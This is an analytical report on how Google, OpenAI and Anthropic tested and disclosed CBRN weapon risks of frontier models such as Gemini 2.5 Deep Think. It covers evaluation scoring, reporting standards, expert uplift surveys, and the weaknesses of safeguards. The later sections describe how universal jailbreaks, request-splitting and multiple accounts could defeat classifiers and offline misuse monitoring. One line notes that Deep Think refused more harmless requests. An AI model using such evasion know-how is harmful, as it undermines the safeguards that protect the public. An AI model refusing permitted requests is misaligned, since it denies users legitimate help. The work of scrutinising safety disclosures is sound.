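Google explained the method in the technical report. Google gave the model 32 hours per challenge, which could be split into, for example, 43 runs of 45 minutes. It made 64 such runs, repeatedly drew random samples of 43 from them, and took the best score in each sample. Taking the best score raises the result. For example, a model that finds a full solution in 5% of its runs and otherwise scores 0 has an average score of 0.05. The chance that at least one of 43 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or about 0.89, so its best-of-43 score is about 0.89.

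Taking the best run is fair if the user can tell which run is best. On most RE-Bench challenges the model has access to its own score, so it can keep its strongest solution. Google used the average on the one challenge without that access.

Google's conclusion stayed the same after the correction. It still wrote in the May card that the model averaged "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance", which is hard to reconcile with the corrected score of 0.73. It dropped that sentence in the technical report and wrote that the model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best expert-written ones. It said it had set the alert threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them unusually easy for AI. This is reasonable, but Google did not publish the threshold, so readers could not see how close the model had come to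 it.

An average is more sensible for the multiple-choice CBRN tests, because someone who does not know the answer cannot pick out the correct one from 100 runs. The open-ended questions are harder to score, because an attacker could ask for the same protocol many times and might recognise a good answer by comparing it with published papers or trying it in a laboratory. Google did not say how many answers its specialists saw for each question, or whether they judged the typical answer or the best one.

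## How the CBRN tests were reported, compared with OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4

Readers could check very little of the reasoning behind the CBRN conclusion in Google's May card. In June 2025, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* also objected that Google had given no human scores for comparison with its six multiple-choice results. Readers could not tell whether Google thought 2.5 Pro was weaker than a human expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

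Stein-Perlman found similar faults at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published its system card for o3, a reasoning model, on 16 April, the same day Google published its first card for 2.5 Pro. In it, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described that test as nearing saturation. These results look more like evidence that o3 had the dangerous ability than that it lacked it, and OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise.

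Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May. It said that Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities and that Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern. Unlike Google and OpenAI, it gave thresholds for many of its individual tests, but it mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds "absurd", including one for a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. In Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that Anthropic set this threshold at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the model's users would apparently have needed 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic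 did not give the range of possible scores.

Anthropic had also said, when reporting on the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that it considered its LAB-Bench test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It did not repeat this in the Claude 4 card. Three of Google's six scores came from LAB-Bench.

Anthropic published more, which exposed it to more of this criticism. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the documents in July 2025. Anthropic's had 122 pages, including 16 on CBRN tests; OpenAI's had about 31, including four on biology; and Google's May card had 17, including three on CBRN. The institute rated Anthropic's level of detail on these tests as high and the other two as moderate.

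### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what a company should disclose about each test, which is a better measure of openness than page counts. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Eight people wrote it, including researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), METR, SecureBio and Stanford, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score.

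| Group | Criteria | Example of what a company should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and the answer format |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, and the methods used to bring out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores with a measure of uncertainty |
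| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. On uncertainty, for example, the minimum is reporting a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires reporting the number of test runs. A company that meets only the minimum partially satisfies the criterion and gets half a point.

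The information has to be in the document itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. If a test's designers published expert scores in their own paper and the company left them out, the company gets no credit for them. However, a company can withhold hazardous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report.

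STREAM grades the reporting, not the safety of the model. A company could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test of a dangerous model, because the criteria are meant to let outsiders notice such problems.

### How the three companies scored

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped to write the STREAM standard, applied it to one document from each company: OpenAI's o3 card, Anthropic's Claude 4 card and the Gemini 2.5 Pro card of 27 June. They chose public reports on leading models from companies that had committed to testing for chemical and biological risk and had disclosed enough to compare. Other companies had published no report on their main models or gave too little detail. Google was therefore compared with two of the most open companies in the industry. All three companies had written their reports before STREAM existed.

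For most tests, two authors separately graded every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and occasionally by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. Because time was short, only one author initially assessed the Gemini card, though all three later discussed it in detail. Five days after publishing the paper, they added a spreadsheet with the reasons for their grades, so readers can dispute individual decisions.

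The number of criteria that apply depends on the test. For a multiple-choice test without a human comparison, the six criteria on grading written answers and the three on human baselines do not apply, which leaves 19.

| Document | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (its best results) | 5 of 19 | 26% |
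| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |

Google's best result was lower than both of these OpenAI results. The counts are rough, because they weight every criterion equally and count a partly met criterion the same as a fully met one. But they show that Google could have disclosed more by copying its rivals. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one of the three companies, and eight of those were fully met.

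Google did better than OpenAI and Anthropic on one point, because only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology scores, which show how far a score might be off by chance. But unlike the other two, it did not give human experts' scores on the virology test.

### Adding expert scores to Google's results

Google's chart showed that 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models, but without expert scores, readers could not tell how good it was. To show how much this omission mattered, Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

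The missing expert scores matter because Reed and colleagues consider performance below expert level a natural threshold for ruling out risk, and 2.5 Pro was not clearly below expert level on any of the tests. The scores were in three papers that were public before Google released the June card, so adding them would have taken little work. McCaslin and colleagues accept leaving out a human comparison for good reasons, such as cost or legal limits, if the company states them.

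The virology comparison is flawed, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge, because the experts took SecureBio's harder version of the test, while Google used the single-answer version. On a question with *n* statements, a random guesser has a 1/*n* chance of picking the single correct one, but a 1/2ⁿ chance of marking all of them correctly. With five statements, those chances are one in five and one in 32. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the harder version, answering questions in their own specialities with internet access. They would probably have scored higher on Google's version, so the chart makes the model look better against them than it should.

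The overall finding does not depend on the virology test. Of the five remaining tests, 2.5 Pro beat the experts on at least two and plausibly matched them on the rest.

OpenAI's results show that the single-answer format can also hide progress. In that format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended version, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had published its card before SecureBio released that recommendation. Google cited SecureBio's paper in its May card and said it had used the single-answer format, but did not say that the recommended version was harder.

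### What none of the companies supplied

There were seven criteria that none of the three companies met. Among these, Reed and colleagues highlight example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

Example questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic reported results on 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons, so readers did not know whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. A company may worry that an example would help attackers or leak into the training data of future models. Reed and colleagues answer that the company can black out the dangerous parts, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study, and that one question reveals little of a test. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025), from the AI industry's own Frontier Model Forum, also lists task examples among the information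 that companies can publish responsibly.

The case for publishing full elicitation details is weaker, because the details may help attackers or competitors. The Forum reserves in-depth evaluation methods for trusted networks. But without some detail, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Stein-Perlman cites a set of cybersecurity tests on which a Meta model scored 5% and other researchers reached 100% with better elicitation. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies give the sensitive details to an independent group, which could publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice.

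Google's most serious omission is that it did not state what would have changed its conclusion, since its CBRN verdict depended on qualitative judgement. In an invented example of such a statement from McCaslin and colleagues, a company tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include scoring above the expert average on two or more tests and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Anthropic came closest to such a statement with its thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine them.

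Companies can reasonably object to fixed rules of this kind because the tests are new and experts may need to weigh unexpected evidence. Reed and colleagues therefore ask for an indicative list that a company could later revise. Such a list would still make it harder for a company to move the threshold after seeing the results.

Reed and colleagues left red-teaming and human uplift studies out of their comparison because STREAM does not cover them, and they did not grade Google's open-ended questions. They therefore graded the evidence that mattered less to Google's conclusion, though Google had disclosed even less about the rest. They accept that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently, and that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry.

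### Whether the tests measure real risk

Better reporting cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than the others Google used, because its questions cover practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. In ProtocolQA, models must find errors that the designers inserted into public protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct versions. To Ho and Berg, many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy seem more like a science quiz, perhaps because its designers built it to help models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

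They found that LAB-Bench and the Proxy were largely saturated by June 2025, while scores on the virology test could still rise. Five of Google's six scores therefore came from the two less informative collections, and the sixth came from an easier version of the virology test.

Some sceptics doubt that even a perfect score would mean much. They argue that making a weapon takes manual skill learned in the laboratory, as well as a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg agree that written tests largely miss these obstacles, but reply that expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and that many people already have access to laboratories. Trials in which novices carry out real laboratory work would give better evidence, though they are expensive and might still mislead. For example, supplying the laboratory removes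 an obstacle that a real attacker would face, and a short trial gives novices less time than an attacker would have.

Ho and Berg conclude that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but do make the risk plausible enough to justify precautions.

### Reporting since 2025

Reed and colleagues recommended that others repeat their comparison on newer models, but nobody appears to have published STREAM grades for a 2026 report. The closest substitute, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), is broader and less exact. It ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing OpenAI's wider range of tests and work with external testers.

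Some later reports include the details that Google left out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model tested on the 107 of 279 virology questions that need no images. In a few sentences, it gives the answer format, the scoring rule and the experts' score of 21.1% on the same questions, and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test.

Expert scores have become less useful for ruling out risk. In 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased OpenAI model on the full virology test. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to beat them all.

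## August 2025: Deep Think triggers the CBRN early warning

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and its model card on 1 August 2025, so users did not have to wait for safety results as they had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were less reassuring than Pro's, because Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1 and could not tell whether the model had also reached the CCL.

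Google introduced Deep Think in a May post, also titled *Gemini 2.5*, as an enhanced reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro. It said it was taking extra time to run more frontier safety evaluations and consult safety experts, and that trusted testers would get the model before the public did. In August, Google released Deep Think only to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, which cost $250 a month according to Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025).

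### What Google concluded

In the card, Google wrote that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to count as reaching the early warning. Google needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. The results table has "CCL not reached" beside every CCL except CBRN Uplift Level 1, where Google wrote that it needed more evaluation and had put safeguards in place.

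Google explains its decision most clearly on page 19 of 20, where it says it added the safeguards because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL. A company could use that phrase whether it put the chance at 5% or 60%. Google gave no probability and no date for finishing the study. A year later, Google DeepMind's Helen King said the company had not yet found a model at the threshold, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

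Google also did not say which type of CBRN knowledge had set off the alert. In June it had said 2.5 Pro had detailed knowledge of the biological, radiological and nuclear domains. For Deep Think it wrote "CBRN domains", which includes chemistry, although it still did not ask the model open-ended questions about chemical risks.

### How the finding reached the public

Google's launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, does not mention CBRN weapons or the early warning. Google reported that Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on content safety but refused more harmless requests. It also wrote that it was "taking a deeper look at risks that come with increased complexity", including through safeguards planned for CCLs, and referred readers to the model card for details.

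On launch day, Willison listed five highlights from the model card, including the training hardware and the knowledge cutoff, but not the CBRN result.

Other coverage confused the alert threshold with the CCL. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model "may have" reached the alert threshold, although Google had said that it did. The article then said that the model could significantly aid low-resourced actors in developing weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the definition of the CCL. This more or less implied that the model had reached the CCL, which Google had left as an open question.

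*Gemini Deep Think “Critical Capability Levels”*, in the newsletter Natural 20, had a headline in which AI researchers warned that the model "might be at" those levels. "Might" was correct, but the finding was Google's own, and only one CCL might have been reached. The newsletter did not mention the alert threshold.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described the position more accurately, writing that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could neither prove that their new models posed these risks nor rule it out. In a later summary in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote that three leading developers could not rule out misuse of their models to help create biological weapons. If Google was one of the three, this statement is more specific than Google's model card, which does not single out biology.

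### What the internal tests found

Google gave Deep Think the same six multiple-choice tests as 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all of them, but this time Google did not describe the differences as statistically significant. Google again compared the model only with other Gemini models. The scores could add little to the case for an alert, because 2.5 Pro had already matched or beaten human experts on these tests.

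Deep Think's open-ended answers were also often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than those earlier models gave to the same prompts. In particular fields, some were more precise and "practically realistic". But the specialists again found that the model did not consistently or completely get a user through all the key bottleneck steps.

Google then added a form of testing that it had not reported for 2.5 Pro. Eight of its own experts and seven from outside red-teamed specific scenarios in depth, examining every part of the route to an attack based on what a low-resourced actor would need. Google chose the scenarios using early signs from its regular tests and the model's current performance, so the experts concentrated on areas that already looked worrying. This is a sensible way to search for danger, but the results do not show how much the model would help with a typical scenario.

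Google then surveyed the experts on how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save the attacker. The experts disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but they estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. Google said this assessment, combined with the model's general capabilities, was the main reason it decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

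### What the outside groups found

The seven outside experts took part in an exercise that Google organised. Google also gave the model to specialist groups that chose their own methods, an arrangement it compared to an external audit. These groups had regularly tested earlier models and generally found that the models could not turn their knowledge into complete, error-free protocols.

Google had only interim results for Deep Think. The groups found that the model was good at breaking down complex questions, planned better than before and sometimes gave technical help that a user could act on. But its answers varied, and some contained mistakes that only an expert would notice. Google concluded that the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessors but shared some of their limitations.

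A low-resourced actor would probably miss such mistakes, so the interim findings were somewhat more reassuring than Google's own red-teaming. Google released the model before the groups had finished testing it. As with 2.5 Pro, Google did not name the groups in the card and published no scores.

### How far the experts' estimates can be trusted

The survey matched the definition of the CCL more closely than any of Google's other tests, because the experts estimated how much the model would increase an attacker's chance of success.

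It is still hard to draw a conclusion about a whole attack from "substantial uplift in some parts". If the steps are independent, a model that triples the chance of getting past one of them also triples the chance of completing the attack. That could be an increase from one in ten million to three in ten million, or from one in 100 to three in 100. The framework does not specify whether "substantial" refers to the ratio or to the absolute difference. If the absolute difference matters, the answer depends largely on the baseline, which the experts disagreed about.

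The estimates were also the judgements of fifteen people, a small panel for four kinds of weapon. Google did not say how many of them assessed each kind or whether its own experts agreed with the outsiders. Its employees might have had a reason to play down the danger, but that bias is less of a concern here because the result was unwelcome for the company.

A trial already under way when Deep Think came out shows how estimates can differ from measured results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.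 Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no benefit. However, the share of people who completed each intermediate step was higher in the group with models for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

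This pattern resembles Google's report that Deep Think helped at some stages but did not reliably get a user through the whole route. The trial does not show that Google's experts were wrong, because so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion. Deep Think also came out in the trial's sixth week, so the results mostly reflect other models, and the tasks covered only one kind of biological work.

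The trial is also a reason to be cautious about surveys. Over the weeks, participants without AI models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those who had the models became less convinced that they did help. Google's experts had at least used Deep Think themselves, but Google did not report that anyone had tried the model's advice in a laboratory, where some of its weaknesses might have appeared.

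By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. In many cases the models did even better alone, which suggests that the novices were not using the models to their full ability. An expert who knows what to ask may therefore see more of a model's ability than a low-resourced actor would.

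### What Google withheld

Google published none of the survey's figures, so readers do not know how much likelier the experts thought an attack would become, how much time they thought the model would save, or how much their baselines differed. Google also did not publish the alert threshold or explain how it weighed the red-teaming against the other evidence.

Google gave a reason for withholding only the details of the threat models, which it kept secret to prevent misuse. That is a good reason, because a list of the steps that stop most attackers, with notes on how to get past them, would help an attacker. It applies much less to a summary of the survey. Google could have reported the middle estimate and the range without naming a weapon or a step. This would have told attackers little more than the word "substantial" did, and readers could have judged whether the experts meant a 20% increase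 or a tenfold one.

A later framework shows that a developer can publish numerical thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets one threshold at 10% of ratings reaching expert level and another at 70% of red teams having had a qualifying conversation with the model. Further thresholds apply to the likelihood of delivering a weapon and of causing mass casualties. In the published results, all four CBRN domains passed the 10% and 70% thresholds, but only the radiological domain passed the thresholds for both delivery and mass casualties. Readers can therefore argue that the 10% and 70% thresholds are too low because they did not distinguish between the domains, but people outside Google cannot criticize its alert threshold in this way.

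### The version that Google tested

Google tested Deep Think's CBRN abilities without the safeguards that it later added. This was the right way to test for the CCL, which describes what a model can do without safeguards. The results therefore do not show how much dangerous help a subscriber could get from the released product.

The tested version also differed slightly from the one that subscribers received. Google tested a preliminary implementation with a slightly different prompt for guiding the model's thinking, then changed how the system ran so that it could better handle long outputs. Google did not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment, but it published no comparison. Better handling of long outputs could matter for a detailed laboratory protocol, so the released version may have been slightly more capable than the tested one. A more capable version would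 still have triggered the alert, but the difference might matter for a model close to the CCL.

In the app, Deep Think could also search the web and run code automatically. Google did not say whether the experts had those tools when they assessed the model. If they lacked them, they may have underestimated what the released system could do without its safeguards.

On the same day, Google gave a stronger version of Deep Think to a small group of mathematicians and academics. That version had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and took hours to reason about hard problems. The card gives no separate CBRN result for this version.

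### Why 2.5 Pro and Deep Think received different verdicts

In June, Google wrote that 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL because the model did not "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks. In August, Google used the same words about Deep Think's open-ended answers but did not conclude that the model was below the CCL. If inconsistency had been enough to place 2.5 Pro below the CCL, it should have been enough for Deep Think too.

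The two verdicts are compatible if Google treated inconsistency as one piece of evidence among several. Google had also described 2.5 Pro's uplift over an open-source search as "incremental", while the experts found that Deep Think gave "substantial" uplift in some parts of the route. That new evidence could reasonably outweigh an unchanged finding about consistency. But in that case the reason Google gave in June looks incomplete, because Google did not tell readers that a model could fail this test of consistency and still be at the CCL.

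Another difficulty is that the testing had changed along with the model. Google said it had "additionally" carried out in-depth red-teaming for Deep Think.

| Model | Regular internal tests | Regular tests with in-depth expert red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below the alert threshold | No result published |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | No separate verdict published | At the alert threshold; CCL not ruled out |

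A reader would need one of the missing results to separate the two effects. If the same experts had examined 2.5 Pro on the same scenarios and found little uplift, the alert would clearly reflect a more capable model. If they had found substantial uplift, 2.5 Pro would probably have been at the alert threshold in the spring, when Google reported that it was not.

There is evidence for both explanations of the warning, a more capable model and better testing. Deep Think was more capable in general. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for 2.5 Pro, and gave better answers to the same CBRN prompts. Google also chose the red-teaming scenarios partly from signs in its regular tests, so those signs had probably appeared before the experts began. But Google also wrote that its "evolving evaluations process" had improved its ability to identify areas of significant uplift.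 This suggests that some of what the experts found could have been present but unnoticed in an earlier model.

The explanation is most likely a mixture, but the card doesn't include enough information to estimate the proportions. Google could have learned more by giving the same panel 2.5 Pro, since that model was widely available and the scenarios already existed. If Google did this, it did not publish the result.

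### What the alert implies for the safety buffer

In its 17 June technical report, Google inferred from 2.5 Pro's results that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN CCL. Forty-five days later, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL.

Ideally, an alert comes while the model is still clearly below the CCL, so that Google has time to prepare. With Deep Think, the alert came at the same time as doubt about whether the model had reached the CCL.

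The buffer may still have been large enough, because Deep Think may have been below the CCL and Google's tests too imprecise to show it. On the invented scale used earlier, the alert threshold was 60 and the CCL was 80. Suppose Deep Think scored 70 on a test that can be wrong by up to 12 points in either direction. Its true ability would be between 58 and 82, so Google would report an alert and be unable to rule out that the model had reached the CCL.

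Errors of that size also reduce how much progress the buffer can absorb. If *e* is the largest error, a model that tests just below the alert threshold *a* could really be at *a* + *e*. The earlier condition, *a* + *g* ≤ *c*, then becomes

*a* + *e* + *g* ≤ *c*.

With an error of 12 points, the 20-point buffer leaves room for a gain of only 8.

If Deep Think really had reached the CCL, the two main explanations are that ability had grown by more than the whole buffer since the spring, or that the spring tests had underestimated 2.5 Pro. A larger buffer or more frequent testing would help with rapid growth, while underestimation would require better tests. Google has published neither the size of the CBRN buffer nor the margin of error in its judgements, so outsiders cannot tell which problem it faced, if either.

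Google has a good reply to the charge that its procedure failed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) does not rely on the buffer alone, but also calls for tests of any leading model that might show an exceptional gain. Because of "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and 2.5 Pro, Google ran the full set of tests on Deep Think before release rather than assuming it was safe based on the result for 2.5 Pro. The June report had also counted extra rounds for exceptional progress as part of Google's regular testing, so Google could argue that the earlier inference stopped applying once a model showed such progress.

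That reply is convincing about Deep Think, but it makes the inference less useful for other models. Someone at Google has to recognise that a model is exceptional before deciding to test it, and Google has not published a rule for doing so. Deep Think was an easy case because its scores in mathematics and coding were so much higher. But it performed broadly like 2.5 Pro on Google's test of machine learning research, and on a par with earlier models on the situational awareness tests. A future model could improve sharply in laboratory knowledge without standing out on the measures Google checks first.

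The spring tests might also have given more warning than they did. Under the framework, Google tries to test a model with scaffolding, meaning supporting software and prompts, so that the tests also cover systems it is likely to build from that model. Deep Think was close to being such a system. Subscribers used it by selecting 2.5 Pro in the app and switching on Deep Think, and one of its main advantages was developing many ideas at once and combining them. Testers could have approximated this by running 2.5 Pro many times and combining its best answers. They could not have fully reproduced Deep Think, because Google had also trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques. Google did not publish how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the extra thinking, so it is unclear to what extent Google could have anticipated the alert.

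## What the Deep Think card said about safeguards

A company can argue that an AI model is safe to release because the model lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards stop people from using that ability. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) observed that the leading companies moved from the first argument to the second between May and August 2025. Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, so its case for releasing the model depended on the safeguards.

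Google described its safeguards in about a page at the end of the Deep Think card. It explained what kinds it had and how it expected them to work together, but did not report how well any of them worked.

### The five safeguards

| Safeguard | What Google stated | What a reader would need to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Internal experts and outside partners identified the bottleneck steps in possible attacks and keep revising this work | Whether an independent group agreed that the work covered the likeliest routes to an attack |
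| Model-level and system-level interventions | These prevent answers that would materially assist a CBRN attack, and rate limits make it harder to extract harmful information | What the interventions are, how often they fail, and how often they block harmless requests |
| Usage monitoring | An automated process flags possible misuse, then people, including CBRN experts, review what it flagged | How much misuse the automated process catches, and how soon a person reviews it |
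| Account enforcement | After human review, Google may disable accounts in egregious cases | What counts as egregious, and what stops a banned user from opening another account |
| Red-teaming of the safeguards | Teams continually try to defeat the safeguards, and Google uses the results to improve them | How many people tried, for how long, what they found and whether Google fixed it |

Google uses threat modelling to decide which answers to block. Blocking help with a few bottleneck steps could stop an attack while hindering students and vaccine researchers far less than blocking everything about dangerous pathogens would. This depends on Google having found the right steps. If an attacker takes a route that its experts did not consider, the other safeguards may not cover it.

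Google did not say what its interventions were. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) gives the usual meanings of "model-level" and "system-level." Model-level safeguards change the model itself, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers, screen requests and answers without changing the model.

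Having both layers helps because a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safeguards, may defeat one and not the other. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous answer in ten. Together they miss only one in 100 if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they always miss the same answers. A reader would therefore want to know how often the whole system fails, as well as what it consists of.

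The monitoring works offline, after the user has received the answer. This lets Google use slower and more powerful methods than it could while someone is waiting, but it cannot take the answer back. Google argued that making a CBRN weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, so it would have many chances to notice. If *d* is the chance of flagging any one dangerous exchange and an attack needs *n* of them, the chance of flagging at least one is

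1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If Google had a 5% chance of flagging each of 50 exchanges, it would flag at least one in about 92% of cases. If the chance were 0.1%, it would flag at least one in only about 5% of cases. Google's argument is reasonable, but the protection it implies depends almost entirely on this chance, *d*, and Google gave no indication of how large it is.

The formula also holds only if the exchanges are independent. In practice, a method that gets past the monitor once will probably work again. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers may also split a request into harmless-looking steps or spread it across several accounts. If an attacker uses ten accounts and only one is flagged, a reviewer may see only a tenth of the plan.

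Account enforcement has a similar weakness. Google can disable the account of someone it catches, but it did not say whether it checks subscribers' identities, which would make it harder for that person to open another. The price of Google AI Ultra probably deters casual misuse more than it deters someone planning an attack.

Google's red teams looked for query-specific jailbreaks, which work on one question, and universal jailbreaks, which work on many. An attacker needs a new query-specific jailbreak for each blocked step, but can use one universal jailbreak for the whole plan. If an attack needs answers to 40 blocked questions and each query-specific jailbreak takes ten hours to find, the attacker faces 400 hours of work, with many failed attempts for the monitors to notice. A universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find would remove most of that protection. Google did not say whether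 its teams had found a universal jailbreak, or whether any still worked at launch.

### The internal safety case

Google wrote a safety case based on the safeguards and the red-teaming results, and the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch. Google did not publish the safety case or a summary of its argument. Its conclusion appears only in the card, which says the safeguards "address the risks we have identified".

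That phrase does not show how much risk remained, since a safeguard might address a risk by nearly eliminating it or by cutting it in half. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that a safety case should consider how likely misuse is and how serious the consequences would be, but it did not say how low the remaining risk had to be. Google also did not say in the card how likely it thought misuse was. It did note that an attacker would still need specialised skills and access to restricted tools and materials, which may have been part of the argument.

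The council's review is some evidence that the argument was sound. Colleagues who did not build the safeguards can find mistakes in them, especially if they can stop a release, and according to the card, the council makes release decisions. But its members judge safety on behalf of a company that also wants to sell the product. Google also did not say whether the council asked for changes to the safety case or the safeguards.

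Google has since said little more about how such reviews work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, notes that the April 2026 version still does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Security level 2

These safeguards do little if someone steals the model's weights, so Google also needed to show that it could protect the weights. Google wrote in the card that its security was already aligned with RAND's level 2. It called this level "required" by the framework, but the framework only recommends it.

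RAND (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably keep out. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, including capable groups that are not prioritising the company. The measures RAND suggests for it include guarded data centres, hardware security keys, logs of all sensitive interactions and mandatory external reviews. Level 3 should also stop cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND warns that level 2 does not cover insiders, even though they are one of the biggest risks at that level.

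Google DeepMind said in the framework that it refers to the principles behind RAND's levels, not the specific measures RAND lists. A company can therefore be "aligned" with level 2 without having adopted every measure. This is a legitimate use of the list, which RAND does not intend as a compliance standard, but it leaves outsiders with nothing definite to check.

Stein-Perlman called the claim "totally credible", although Google had given no evidence for it. Level 2 consists largely of good industry practice, which one would expect Google to follow. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were roughly at the point of finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. The speaker acknowledged that no company had stated this publicly, so the estimate only weakly supports Google's claim.

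Stein-Perlman objected that level 2 is too low. Google had recommended it because the low-resourced actors it was worried about were unlikely to be able to steal the weights. But a criminal group could steal the weights and publish them, sell them, or store them so badly that others obtained them. A low-resourced actor would then only need to download the model. For this reason, Stein-Perlman thought level 3 was appropriate for the models of summer 2025.

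This objection is strong because Google's reason covers only direct theft. In Google's favour, a group that stole a valuable model might keep it secret to profit from it. Google also says its security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends, but the card does not show whether it did for Deep Think.

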